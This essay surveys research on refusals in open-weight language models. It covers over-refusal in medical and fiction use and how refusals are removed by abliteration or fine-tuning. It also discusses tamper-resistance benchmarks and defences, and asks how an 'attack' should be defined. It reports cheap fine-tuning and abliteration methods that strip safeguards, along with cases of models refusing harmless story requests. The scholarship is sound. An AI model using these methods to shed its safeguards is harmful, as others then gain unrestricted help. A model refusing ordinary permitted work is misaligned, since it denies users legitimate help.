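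A service for patients has a harder problem. A harm-reduction charity, for example, might want a chatbot for people who use drugs and won't see a doctor. In Gringras's test, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 covered 90.5% of the sensitive steps for doctors but only 72.4% for patients. The charity's easiest remedy would be to tell the model that it works for a harm-reduction service, using the system instructions (standing directions that a deployer places before every conversation). The results don't show whether this would close the gap, because Gringras gave every model the same generic instruction to be a helpful assistant.

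Changing the weights to remove refusals would do little for Llama 4 Maverick, another open-weight model in the test. It covered only 54.8% of the sensitive steps even when a doctor asked, and a smaller share of the ordinary ones. Most of its omissions seem to come from missing knowledge, so without refusals it would give poor advice more readily. GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions, nearly always because it had hit the limit on output length, though a user might mistake the blank answers for refusals.

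Gringras's percentages shouldn't be read as a refusal rate for medicine, because he designed the cases so that good care would conflict with safety training and kept only those that at least four models failed in trials. The grading is also questionable. Claude Opus 4.6, the main grader, found a harmful omission in 551 responses, but Gemini 3 Flash found none in 477 of those. Two physicians agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Gemini's scores still show models giving doctors more information, but the gap is smaller and comes largely from Llama 4.

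None of these studies describes a hospital that retrained an open model because it refused too much. Researchers who retrain models for medicine seem more worried that the added training will weaken refusals. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) proposes a way to choose training data that avoids this, and tests safety with 466 questions of the kind patients ask. A model gets the best possible score on its harmfulness scale by refusing or by steering the patient towards something safe. That standard is sensible for a public chatbot facing requests for dangerous advice, but a hospital that had deliberately made its model franker with clinicians would need a different test, because this one could score the improvement as harm.

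The medical case for changing a model's refusals is therefore plausible but largely unproven. It is strongest for services like the imaginary charity, which help patients directly with subjects such as drug use, self-harm and sexual health. These services would have to show that neither another model nor better instructions gave their patients what they needed.

### What about fiction?

Writers have complained about refusals for years. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), researchers asked comedians to try writing with popular language models. Four complained that the models wouldn't help with sexually suggestive material, and three complained that they wouldn't help with offensive jokes. Another said that a model refused to write anything dark, apparently because it treated the comedian as suicidal.

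One comedian objected that writing comedy involves producing a lot of bad or offensive material and then deciding what to cut, but the model was cutting material before the writer could explore it. Another participant thought performers should be able to set the filters themselves. Abliteration.ai comes close to this by letting customers write their own filters.

Open-weight models also refuse harmless story requests. *MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests for models that handle images, gives two examples from Meta's Llama 3.2. Asked for a five-sentence story about a doctor and a nurse, based on a photograph, the model replied that it couldn't create sexually explicit content. Asked for one about two people with different abilities in mathematics, it urged the user to seek help if they were considering suicide. Neither request was dark or sexual. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) catalogues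 the stock phrases that GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models use to refuse, including one that turns down explicit content and offers to help with other story ideas. This shows that models refuse such requests often enough to have a stock phrase for it, but a collection of refusals can't show how many requests the models fulfilled.

*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests models on designing interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content", and kept refusing when the researchers tried again. An OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. Fable 5 still ranked second overall, so the refusals were a nuisance in an otherwise very good tool.

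These examples and complaints don't show how often any current model refuses lawful fiction about violence, abuse or sex, and some of them concern stories that nobody could object to. Demand for uncensored models is easier to see. Many people who use them for role-play presumably tried an ordinary model first, but the models' popularity doesn't show that their users had no other option.

Security, medical and fiction users often have good reason to change refusals. A novelist can first try a different model, including one that never had refusals, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1. A publisher can write system instructions explaining that the user is an adult working on a crime novel. If these fail and the writer alters a copy at home to finish a murder scene, it is hard to see who has been wronged. Less is at stake than in a hospital or a cyberattack, but this change also carries less risk.

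However, common methods of removing refusals change far more than the murder scene requires. After abliteration, the novelist's model would also be more likely to help with real weapons. These other refusals matter even more for a company that runs a role-play service, as Muah.AI's trouble with disguised prompts suggests. A reasonable argument for allowing sexual stories between adults does not justify removing the refusals that concern children.

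### What can people try before they change the weights?

Switching models is the easiest remedy and seems the least objectionable, since the user alters nothing. Whether it is also the safer choice depends on whether models that refuse fewer harmless requests also obey more harmful ones. The study of health-care robots found almost no correlation, across 72 models, between refusing harmless instructions and obeying harmful ones. If that holds generally, a clinic can find a model that refuses fewer harmless requests and is just as safe. However, *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of refusals in biology, cites an earlier comparison of 32 models, OR-Bench, that found a strong correlation between blocking toxic prompts and wrongly rejecting harmless ones. On that evidence, a model that refuses fewer harmless questions about medicines will tend to block fewer toxic prompts too.

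The two comparisons used different models and very different prompts, so both results may hold for the material tested. If the charity or the security team switched to a thoroughly permissive model, it could lose more safeguards than it would by carefully changing the model it already has. The fact that modification involves editing a file does not make it the more drastic step.

Writing system instructions takes even less effort and leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can do it. The evidence on whether these instructions work is indirect. Professional framing helped in Gringras's medical cases, but claims of authority did not help the students, who made them in ordinary messages. A deployer can test the instructions in an afternoon by running, with and without them, questions its model has refused.

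Some refusals come from the material a system gives the model and have little to do with the user's question. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) studied systems that look up documents and pass them to a model along with the question. They found that harmful text in the documents could make the model refuse a harmless request, and that the amount and arrangement of the text affected refusals. A hospital that searches its own notes on overdoses could easily run into this problem, which its engineers might solve by choosing shorter or better passages.

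Maskey and colleagues instead shift the model's internal activity, while it is running, towards patterns associated with safe, helpful answers. They report that this reduces mistaken refusals and preserves legitimate ones. The method doesn't edit the model's weights, but users still need them, because an ordinary API to a closed model doesn't let customers change its internal activity. The method therefore falls somewhere between access and modification.

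That leaves a narrow fine-tune, which relaxes particular refusals and tries to keep the rest. There is some reason to think this can work. *BioTIER* describes a project called FalseReject, which reduced mistaken refusals without compromising safety by using training examples from 44 safety categories to teach models to reason through requests in a structured way. A deployer with a list of wrongly refused questions could do something similar, then check that the model still refuses what it should. This takes more skill and effort than running an abliteration tool, which is probably one reason so many people use the tool instead.

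Refusals are also harder to change narrowly in some subjects than in others. A hospital can probably describe the questions about tapering off benzodiazepines that its model should answer, and a publisher can usually tell a murder scene from a request for help with a murder. In biology, according to *BioTIER*, the boundary between dangerous information and ordinary beneficial science is exceptionally narrow. A virologist may have as good a reason as any clinician to want fewer refusals, but someone who relaxes them for her laboratory's questions could easily relax them for closely related dangerous ones too.

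## How do researchers define an attack on an open-weight model?

Researchers who study tampering usually count a change to a model as a successful attack if the model then answers more requests from a list labelled harmful and still works well enough to be useful. Some distinguish between people with different intentions for changing a model when they describe the threat, but intent rarely affects the score.

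### The usual definition, symbol by symbol

Researchers write the definition in different ways, but most versions come close to this one. A model with weights *w* is robust at level *e* if, for every modification *a* in a set *A*:

*H*(*a*(*w*)) ≤ *e* whenever *U*(*a*(*w*)) ≥ (1 − *m*) × *U*(*w*)

Here *a*(*w*) is the model after the modification. *H* is its harmful-compliance score, which measures how fully it answers a fixed set of requests labelled harmful. *U* is its utility, or performance on ordinary tasks, and *m* is the largest share of that utility an attacker can accept losing. The model is robust if no modification in *A* can raise its harmful compliance above *e* while leaving it nearly as capable as it was. A single modification that exceeds this limit shows that the model isn't robust, so robustness depends on the worst result rather than the average.

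The developer supplies *w*, and the evaluator chooses everything else. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set out to give the field a standard test of this kind. They don't use these symbols, but their choices fit the definition closely.

| Symbol | Meaning | Choice by Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Modifications open to the attacker | Nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings tried for each |
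| *H* | How fully the model answers harmful requests | StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 |
| *U* | How well the model does ordinary tasks | Accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test |
| *m* | Utility the attacker can afford to lose | 10% of the model's score before tampering |
| *e* | Highest acceptable harmful compliance | None; they report the highest *H* they found |

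Each choice can change whether a model is judged robust. Hossain and colleagues hardened Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a defence called Booster and then attacked it at two strengths. A weak attack, with at most 64 training steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights) and 2% harmful data, left its harmful-compliance score at 0.07. A full-strength attack raised the score to at least 0.82. An evaluator who had put only the weak attack in *A* would therefore change their verdict from very robust to almost defenceless after adding the full-strength one.

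The score *H* depends on the grader as well as the list of requests. StrongREJECT marks each answer on whether the model complied and on how specific and convincing the answer was. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious kinds of tampering when OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was the grader, and 0.62 when the grader was a smaller model trained to do the same marking. The average would therefore exceed a limit of 0.7 under GPT-4o mini but not under the smaller model, even though both applied the same scheme.

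The utility limit excludes modifications that wreck the model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit and searched only for the highest harmful compliance, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. A model this impaired is unlikely to give much useful help with a crime, even if it agrees to try.

However, different modifiers need different abilities from a model. A fraudster writing scam scripts needs fluent prose and very little science, so a loss of 10% or even 30% on an academic test might not matter. The hospital would care more about whether the model could still find and date episodes of self-harm in clinical notes. Hossain and colleagues defend their choice of MMLU-Pro by reporting that when tampering cut a model's score on it by at least 10%, its scores for conversation, instruction following, mathematics and coding each also fell by at least 10% in 79 to 89% of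 cases. MMLU-Pro is therefore a reasonable proxy for general ability, though not for the abilities a particular user needs.

Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it, so it would already fail if the limit *e* were any stricter than that. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by counting tampering as successful if the model complies with more unsafe prompts than it did before and largely keeps its general capabilities.

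One damaging modification is enough to show that a model isn't robust, but no test can check every modification in *A*, so an evaluator who finds nothing damaging may not have looked hard enough. Evaluators have often missed damaging modifications. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, while the best result that independent testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred training steps.

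### What TamperBench found

The main experiment tests nine kinds of tampering on 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, which have between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Two kinds are ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, six are fine-tuning on harmful data, and one disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs. Abliteration doesn't appear to be among them, which is a notable gap given how many people now use Heretic to do it.

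For each model and kind of tampering, Hossain and colleagues used a program to search through 40 settings, such as how fast to train and for how long. They kept the setting that produced the highest harmful compliance within the 10% limit. Every one of the 21 models had at least one result above 0.74, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

The choice of attack method made little difference. The most effective kind, which trains a model to comply with certain jailbreak prompts, averaged 0.84 across the models, while plain fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.81 or 0.82. Special defences didn't help much either. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack, and like the other 16, they all exceeded 0.74. A smaller trial suggests that size doesn't protect a model, since Llama-3-70B-Instruct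 reached 0.93.

This is strong evidence that a determined modifier can remove refusals from models of this kind, but weaker evidence that the altered models are dangerous. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific, convincing answers, which can still be wrong. A small model might describe a chemical process in confident detail and get it wrong, for example. Estimating how much harm the altered model could do also requires measuring what it knows.

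### How do people weaken refusals by accident?

Hossain and colleagues divide tampering into two types by the modifier's intent. Tampering is accidental if someone adapts a model for a harmless purpose and erodes its safeguards as a side effect, and malicious if they meant to produce harmful or unrestricted behaviour. For example, a hospital has tampered with a model accidentally if teaching it local abbreviations also makes it more likely to write scam scripts.

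The idea goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. They trained on each collection only once and used the officially recommended settings for Llama. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. Training on one collection, Alpaca, raised the share of answers with the worst rating from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

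Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose some of its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. They didn't establish which was responsible. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Mixing examples of good refusals into the Alpaca data helped, but at best it lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure to 19.7%, still well above its level before fine-tuning.

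Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples cost under 20 cents and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten training examples that contained nothing toxic, and these raised Llama's rate from 0% to as much as 72.1%. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged these examples. Someone who inspects the training data can't reliably tell an attack from ordinary use, because harmless-looking data may be part of an attack and truly harmless data can also weaken refusals.

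The harmful instructions in this study came from the uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies forbid. Its measure of harm therefore includes things the two companies prohibit by contract, such as some political campaigning, alongside malware and fraud. TamperBench can also run this test, and Hossain and colleagues found that increases in the test's scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with increases in StrongREJECT scores (1 is a perfect correlation). Two evaluators could choose different, reasonable versions of *H* and disagree about which models the attacks had damaged most.

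TamperBench provides more recent evidence that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after the malicious kinds. The 0.35 probably overstates what normally happens, because Hossain and colleagues also searched 40 settings for the harmless training and kept the most damaging one. The hospital would have no reason to look for such settings. Qi and colleagues tested much older models, but their Llama figures are a better guide to what happens when people follow the instructions.

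*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a well-meaning modifier may publish a fine-tuned model, or offer access to it through an API, without realising that its refusals have weakened. Malicious users can then exploit the model without tampering with it themselves. This is a good reason to score accidental and malicious tampering by the same outcome, as TamperBench does.

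Neither type describes the technician who deliberately relaxes a few clinical refusals but doesn't want a harmful or unrestricted model. Whether a definition of attack can be neutral about people like her is a separate problem.

### What must a defence leave intact?

A developer could satisfy the formal definition by ruining the model before release. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that overwriting the weights with noise would make a model strongly tamper-resistant but useless. The limit on *U* doesn't rule this out, because it restricts only what the attacker can sacrifice.

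Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, deal with this by listing four conditions for a good defence. They call a model that meets them immunised:

- Resistance: harmful training does not push the model's harmfulness above a threshold. In the strong version this holds however long the attacker trains. In the weak version it holds for long enough to exhaust the attacker's budget.
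- Stability: the immunised model does ordinary tasks about as well as the original.
- Generalisation: the protection also works against harmful data that the defender never saw.
- Trainability: people can still teach the model harmless tasks, in roughly the same number of training steps as before.

Resistance is close to the earlier definition, with the threshold replacing *e*. Stability rules out the ruined model. Trainability means the hospital can still teach its model abbreviations, and has no counterpart in TamperBench's definition of successful tampering. A model that nobody could fine-tune for any purpose might do extremely well on TamperBench but would fail the trainability condition.

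Trainability is optional, however, because a defence without it would still stop attackers. Rosati and colleagues recommend it partly because fine-tuning has so many commercial and scientific uses. If a defence blocked harmless training, there would be strong pressure to undo it.

More recent work on immunisation also aims to preserve a model's capacity for harmless training. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) tries to make fine-tuning difficult for a harmful task "but not for other tasks", although its mathematical analysis covers only simple linear models. Training is like walking downhill on a landscape where height represents error, and the method shapes the harmful task's landscape into a long, narrow valley where progress is slow. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that an attacker can still make quick progress if the ground near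 the starting point is steep. It adds a flat plateau around the released weights, and reports more resistance to harmful fine-tuning while largely preserving the model's usefulness and its capacity for harmless training.

All of this depends on someone deciding which training is harmless. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the defender defines harm and sets the threshold, and that any definition may favour some groups over others. They also suggest that future versions could block training in fields that are high-risk but not plainly harmful, such as health, law and finance. A developer who followed that suggestion could try to prevent the hospital's fine-tuning, even if it served patients well.

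### How does TAR turn the definition into training?

Tamirisa and colleagues used a definition of this kind to train a model. Their attacker can alter the weights freely but has limited computing power, enough for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude anyone who could spend a significant fraction of what the original training cost, since such a person could build a model without safeguards anyway. Their method, TAR, looks for weights *w* that make the following sum as small as possible:

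λ₁ × (average over simulated attacks of *L*₁(attack(*w*))) + λ₂ × *L*₂(*w*)

*L*₁ is high when the safeguards fail after an attack, and *L*₂ is high when the model has lost ordinary abilities. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂, which determine how much ability to give up for a given gain in resistance. During training, the program repeatedly runs short simulated attacks on the model, measures how well the safeguards survived, and adjusts the original weights to help the safeguards survive later attacks.

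The sum includes an average over attacks, but robustness is defined by the worst one. A model can therefore do well in this training and still have a weakness that an attacker needs to find only once. Tamirisa and colleagues tested their models with up to 26 attacks and found uneven resistance, particularly to some forms of fine-tuning that need less compute because they adjust only a small part of the model.

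TAR was much better at protecting hazardous knowledge than at preserving refusals. After being attacked, a model trained to withhold hazardous biology answered an average of 35.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for an unprotected model and 25% for random guessing. The improvement in refusals was modest, with jailbreaks succeeding 63.9% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

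When Hossain and colleagues tested a published TAR model, its worst result was only 0.12 below the ordinary version's 0.88. The model had also lost much of its ability before any attack, scoring 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the original. The researchers measure their 10% limit from the lower figure, so the test doesn't penalise a defence for damage done before the attack. They report that damage separately, and readers need both numbers to judge whether the defence was worthwhile.

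### What about evaluators who remove refusals themselves?

Anyone who tests a model only as released can mistake a refusal for ignorance. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to perform better in biology, it scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%.

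*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls its procedure "malicious fine-tuning", although OpenAI's own researchers carried it out as part of safety testing before release. It assumes a much stronger attacker than TAR does, with expert staff and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

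Wallace and colleagues assumed that an open-weight model's refusals would fail and asked what a skilled attacker could then do with the model. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% with little loss of general ability. They also trained it in biology and cybersecurity to make it as capable as possible in those fields. Their approach goes beyond the usual definition of an attack, which concerns only whether refusals survive.

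Removing refusals made a large difference in biology but none in cybersecurity, where the released model had never refused any of the test tasks. Its failures in cybersecurity came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, and extra training barely helped. In biology, the altered model generally did better than other open-weight models, but on average it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be under its "High" risk threshold. As a safeguard, OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology material in the model's pretraining, but in the tests this had no clear effect on what the model knew.

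Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little risk, and OpenAI published the weights. The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model, because their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple. They also didn't give the rival models the same treatment, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. OpenAI had an interest in the result, though an outside organisation, SecureBio, helped with some of the biology tests. The comparisons were with models available in mid-2025, so they don't show how dangerous a newer open-weight model would be.

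Dombrowski and colleagues built a toolkit that lets people other than a model's developer run a similar exercise. It estimates a "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate dangerous capability by multiplying the model's accuracy on questions related to dangerous subjects by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests. A model that is 60% accurate and complies 5% of the time scores 0.03. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the score becomes 0.57 and the safety gap is 0.54.

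The multiplication partly serves the same purpose as TamperBench's utility limit, since a model that complies with every request but has lost its knowledge of biology gets a lower score. It also partly accounts for whether answers are likely to be right, which StrongREJECT doesn't. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap grew with model size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Larger models tend to know more, so their refusals block access to more knowledge. The toolkit includes both abliteration and fine-tuning, and abliteration reduced the quality of the models' answers to ordinary questions less than fine-tuning did.

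Developers seldom report adversarial fine-tuning tests. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported running such tests before release. Evaluators also have no standard measure of an attacker's effort. Some count training steps, while others measure computing power or count words of training data. Casper and colleagues point out that an attacker might complete thousands of training steps in minutes for tens of dollars, so a defence that survives that many may still be weak.

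OpenAI's change to its own model meets TamperBench's definition of successful tampering, since it removed nearly all the refusals and kept the general capabilities. Few people would object, because OpenAI made the change to inform a decision about safety.

The word "malicious" is even less accurate for some of the other model modifiers that Wallace and colleagues mention. Their examples of what a malicious actor might do to refusals include existing "uncensored" models such as R1-1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that the search company Perplexity published under its own name.

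Evaluators must also decide how much to share. Wallace and colleagues only outlined their methods and kept the altered weights private. This gave attackers less help but made the results harder for outsiders to check. The Safety Gap Toolkit and TamperBench are public, so a university or small developer can test a model without OpenAI's resources, but people who only want to remove a model's refusals can use the same software.

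## Can an attack be defined without deciding whose changes are legitimate?

Researchers probably can't define an attack without deciding whose changes are legitimate, as long as "attack" means something that a developer ought to prevent. They can measure how much work it takes to change a model's refusals without judging anyone. But to call some of that work an attack, they have to decide which changes a good safeguard would stop, and in doing so they decide a good deal about whose changes are legitimate.

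Four changes to one imaginary model are a useful test of any definition of an attack. A security firm fine-tunes the model to explain exploits and malware and leaves its other refusals alone. A hospital teaches it local abbreviations and accidentally weakens its refusals. An evaluator trains a copy to comply with everything, to find out how dangerous the model could become, and keeps the copy private. A company removes the model's refusals on politically sensitive subjects, as Perplexity did with R1-1776.

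Few people would call any of these an attack, though some would want to know what else the hospital's model now answers. But almost everyone would say that the fraudster who wants scam scripts is attacking the safeguards. A good definition should separate him from the other four without assuming whose changes are legitimate.

### Five ways to pick out an attack

A researcher could define an attack by who makes the change, what that person intends, the training data, how the model behaves afterwards, or effort alone.

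| A change is an attack if... | Security firm's fine-tune | Hospital's accident | Evaluator's test | Removal of censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone other than the developer makes it | Yes | Yes | Only if the evaluator is an outsider | Yes |
| the modifier intends harmful behaviour | Depends whether explaining exploits is harmful | No | Yes, but for the sake of safety | Depends whether the political answers are harmful |
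| the training data are harmful | Depends who labels the data | No | Yes | Depends who labels the data |
| the model answers more requests labelled harmful | Depends on the list | Yes | Yes | Depends on the list |
| it takes any effort at all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Defining an attack by who makes it works fairly well for a closed model, whose developer decides who may alter it. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, describes an outside attack as one by "an unauthorized or illegitimate user". An inside attack comes from someone who is authorised but uses that access in a way the person who granted it did not approve. But a developer who publishes a model under a permissive licence has authorised everyone to change it, including fraudsters. Nobody who changes the weights is then an outsider if the test is permission, and treating only the developer's own changes as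 innocent would make everyone else who changes them an attacker.

A list of trusted professions wouldn't solve this, because trusted people sometimes do bad things. *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of Yasmin, whose employer lets her read medical records to treat patients. If she reads them to sell the information to insurance companies, her purpose breaks the policy, even though she is the right person using the right account.

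Shirey defines an attack as "an intentional act", so the hospital, which weakened refusals by accident, hasn't attacked anything. The evaluator's case is harder, because deliberately making a model unrestricted is what Hossain and colleagues call malicious tampering. We could excuse the evaluator because the ultimate purpose is safety, but then we have to judge purposes. The company that removes political refusals thinks its purpose is good, while the government that wanted them may think it criminal.

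Intent is also invisible in the finished model. Bishop and colleagues point out that computers can detect accounts and actions, but not why somebody opened a record. A file of weights on a laptop doesn't even have accounts. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) make a similar point in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* about facial recognition, which can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Nobody can therefore run a definition based on intent as a test on a model, though intent can still be useful, since courts routinely infer it from other evidence.

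Hossain and colleagues therefore use training data as a stand-in for intent, with harmless data representing accidents and harmful data representing malice. This is reasonable in a laboratory, where the researchers know why they chose each dataset. Outside the laboratory, the security firm's data would look malicious because it would be full of exploits. Qi and colleagues' examples removed most of Llama's refusals, yet they would look innocent. Abliteration involves no training, so a definition based on training data doesn't cover it.

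It is better to define an attack solely by which requests the model now answers. This definition covers abliteration and doesn't require guessing anyone's motives.

An attack can arguably be defined without considering who makes the request. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, distinguish harm in what an AI system writes from harm in what it does. Deleting an account may be fine or disastrous, depending on whether the user authorised it. But they argue that disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it. If all harmful text were like this, an evaluator could list harmful requests without mentioning who might make them.

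However, Li and Zhao's own examples of harmful content include leaked secrets and instructions for wrongdoing. A password is a leaked secret only if it reaches somebody who shouldn't have it. An explanation of how malware got through a firewall helps both the next intruder and the person repairing the firewall. In both cases, the harm from the same text depends on who reads it, much as the harm from an AI system deleting an account depends on the context. Li and Zhao's distinction is useful, but they leave open which harms are in the output itself, which is most of the problem in security and medicine.

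### How the choice of prompts changes the verdict

Suppose an evaluator has a test of 100 prompts labelled harmful, 30 of them on cybersecurity, and runs it on the security firm's model before and after the fine-tune. The fine-tune doesn't change the model's general abilities.

| Prompts | Answered before | Answered after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on cybersecurity | 2 (6.7%) | 27 (90%) |
| 70 on other subjects | 3 (4.3%) | 3 (4.3%) |
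| All 100 | 5 (5%) | 30 (30%) |

The model's score rises from 5% to 30%, so by Hossain and colleagues' criterion the firm has successfully tampered with it. If the evaluator drops the 30 cybersecurity prompts, the model answers 3 of the remaining 70 both before and after the firm's changes, so the changes don't count as tampering. The weights are the same in both evaluations, so the result depends on whether the evaluator labelled those 30 prompts harmful.

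The number of such prompts matters too. If cybersecurity makes up a share *s* of the test, the model's score after the fine-tune is:

*s* × 90% + (1 − *s*) × 4.3%

If an evaluator sets the limit at 20%, the model fails whenever *s* is above roughly 18%, as it is in the invented test, where *s* is 30%. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a real test that also has 100 prompts, divides them equally among ten categories, including malware and hacking. If the firm's model answered at the same rates there, it would score about 13% and pass.

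The shorter list also depends on a judgment about harm. An evaluator who drops the cybersecurity prompts assumes that answering them does no harm, which is at least as contestable as assuming that it does. The rise from 2 answers to 27 is also a real change, and anyone who downloads the firm's model would want to know about it. A thief can use the file if the firm publishes it, but not if the firm keeps it on its own machines. The weights are the same in both cases, so no test of them can distinguish the two.

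Real lists mostly come from companies' rules for their customers. JailbreakBench chose its categories with reference to OpenAI's usage policies, and one of them covers tailored legal, economic or medical advice. A hospital that trained its model to give patients specific advice could therefore raise the model's harm score by making it better at medicine. *HarmBench* (2024), another widely used test, drew its seven categories from research on misuse and the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. They cover chemical and biological weapons, copyrighted song lyrics, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors.

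HarmBench does give a standard for what belongs on its list. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examined 56 tests, quotes it as covering behaviours that "most reasonable people would not want a publicly available LLM to exhibit". Most reasonable people might not want a public chatbot to write malware but still be content for a security firm to have a private model that does. By HarmBench's own standard, then, its list has little bearing on the firm's model unless the firm publishes that model.

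Human reviewers don't settle what belongs on a list either. Three experts labelled each of the jailbreak prompts that JailbreakBench used to choose an automatic grader. Their labels help to establish whether a grader can recognise compliance, not whether the model ought to have complied. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, notes that JailbreakBench publishes no statistic for how much its human raters agreed on each prompt.

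Some evidence suggests that adding up answers across subjects is a mistake in any case. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tests whether HarmBench measures one trait, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. For the models in HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests, a single underlying dimension could not explain the pattern of answers. The other dimensions may not correspond to subjects such as hacking and weapons, and a different pool of models might give different results, but the finding weakens the case for treating the total as a measure of one thing. An evaluator could report the 30 and the 70 separately without losing anything, and would avoid the dispute about the firm.

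Even with an agreed list, graders can disagree about what counts as complying. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared the verdicts of two AI graders, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B. The correlation between their verdicts was 0.990 on over-refusal but only 0.356 on borderline answers to harmful requests, where they disagreed mostly about answers that included partial disclaimers or indirect help. Some of this disagreement may be ordinary grading error, but deciding whether an answer gave harmful help often seems to require more judgment than deciding whether a model refused a harmless question.

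Words like "harmful" and "attack" both describe something and evaluate it. Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick", and his examples included courage and brutality. Some philosophers think we can always separate the description from the evaluation. John McDowell argued that we often can't, since someone who didn't see the point of calling acts brave might memorise a list of brave acts but wouldn't know which new acts to add to it.

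A benchmark is a list of this kind. A program can apply it to any model without making value judgments, and the scores can be reproducible. But the people who wrote the list had to know what it was for, and they will have to again when a new kind of request appears.

### Does it help to measure only effort?

Defining an attack by effort alone would make every change an attack, so effort works much better as a measurement. An evaluator could report how many training steps, examples or dollars it took to raise a model's answer rate on cybersecurity prompts from 7% to 90%, and the figure would be the same whether a security firm or a fraudster did the training. Hossain and colleagues, for example, needed only 64 training examples to make Llama-3-70B-Instruct comply with most harmful requests.

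This is a good but limited answer to the worry about neutrality. The evaluator still has to choose which refusals to try to change and assume some level of skill and equipment. But the evaluator can make those choices without approving or condemning the change, just as a laboratory can measure how long a safe withstands a drill without judging who might want to open it.

Whether making an open-weight model harder to change is an improvement depends on who downloaded it and what they want to change. A safe that takes more effort to open is usually better, because the buyer is the person it protects and she knows the combination. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has no equivalent way around the added difficulty.

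Albert and colleagues found the same gap in research on facial recognition. They quote an announcement from DARPA, the American military research agency, of a programme to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived", and object that DARPA never says whom it should be safe from or who might deceive it. A photographer at a protest might alter pictures so that software can't pick out the faces. A researcher might use an attack to find out whether a system was trained on a particular person's photograph, which could help that person bring a court case. Most engineers would report a more robust system as progress, even though it would make both of these harder.

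The comparison with facial recognition is inexact because people in front of a camera usually can't opt out, whereas the security firm can often choose another model and so loses less if researchers classify its work as an attack. Political censorship is a closer match. A government could require developers to make political refusals as durable as possible, and the resulting models would rank highest on a scale of the effort needed to remove refusals.

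Albert and colleagues don't entirely avoid the problem. One of their remedies is for machine-learning systems and security toolkits to disable themselves when they detect misuse "or attempts at reconfiguration". Reconfiguring such a tool to protect protesters would presumably trigger the same mechanism as reconfiguring it to find them.

A developer might still defend "more is better" on practical grounds, but doing so gives up the claim to neutrality. The developer might argue that most people who would be put off by the extra effort have bad reasons, or that preventing one catastrophe justifies a great deal of inconvenience to security firms. Either argument could be right, but both depend on judgments about who modifies models and how much their purposes matter.

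### An attack as a breach of a stated policy

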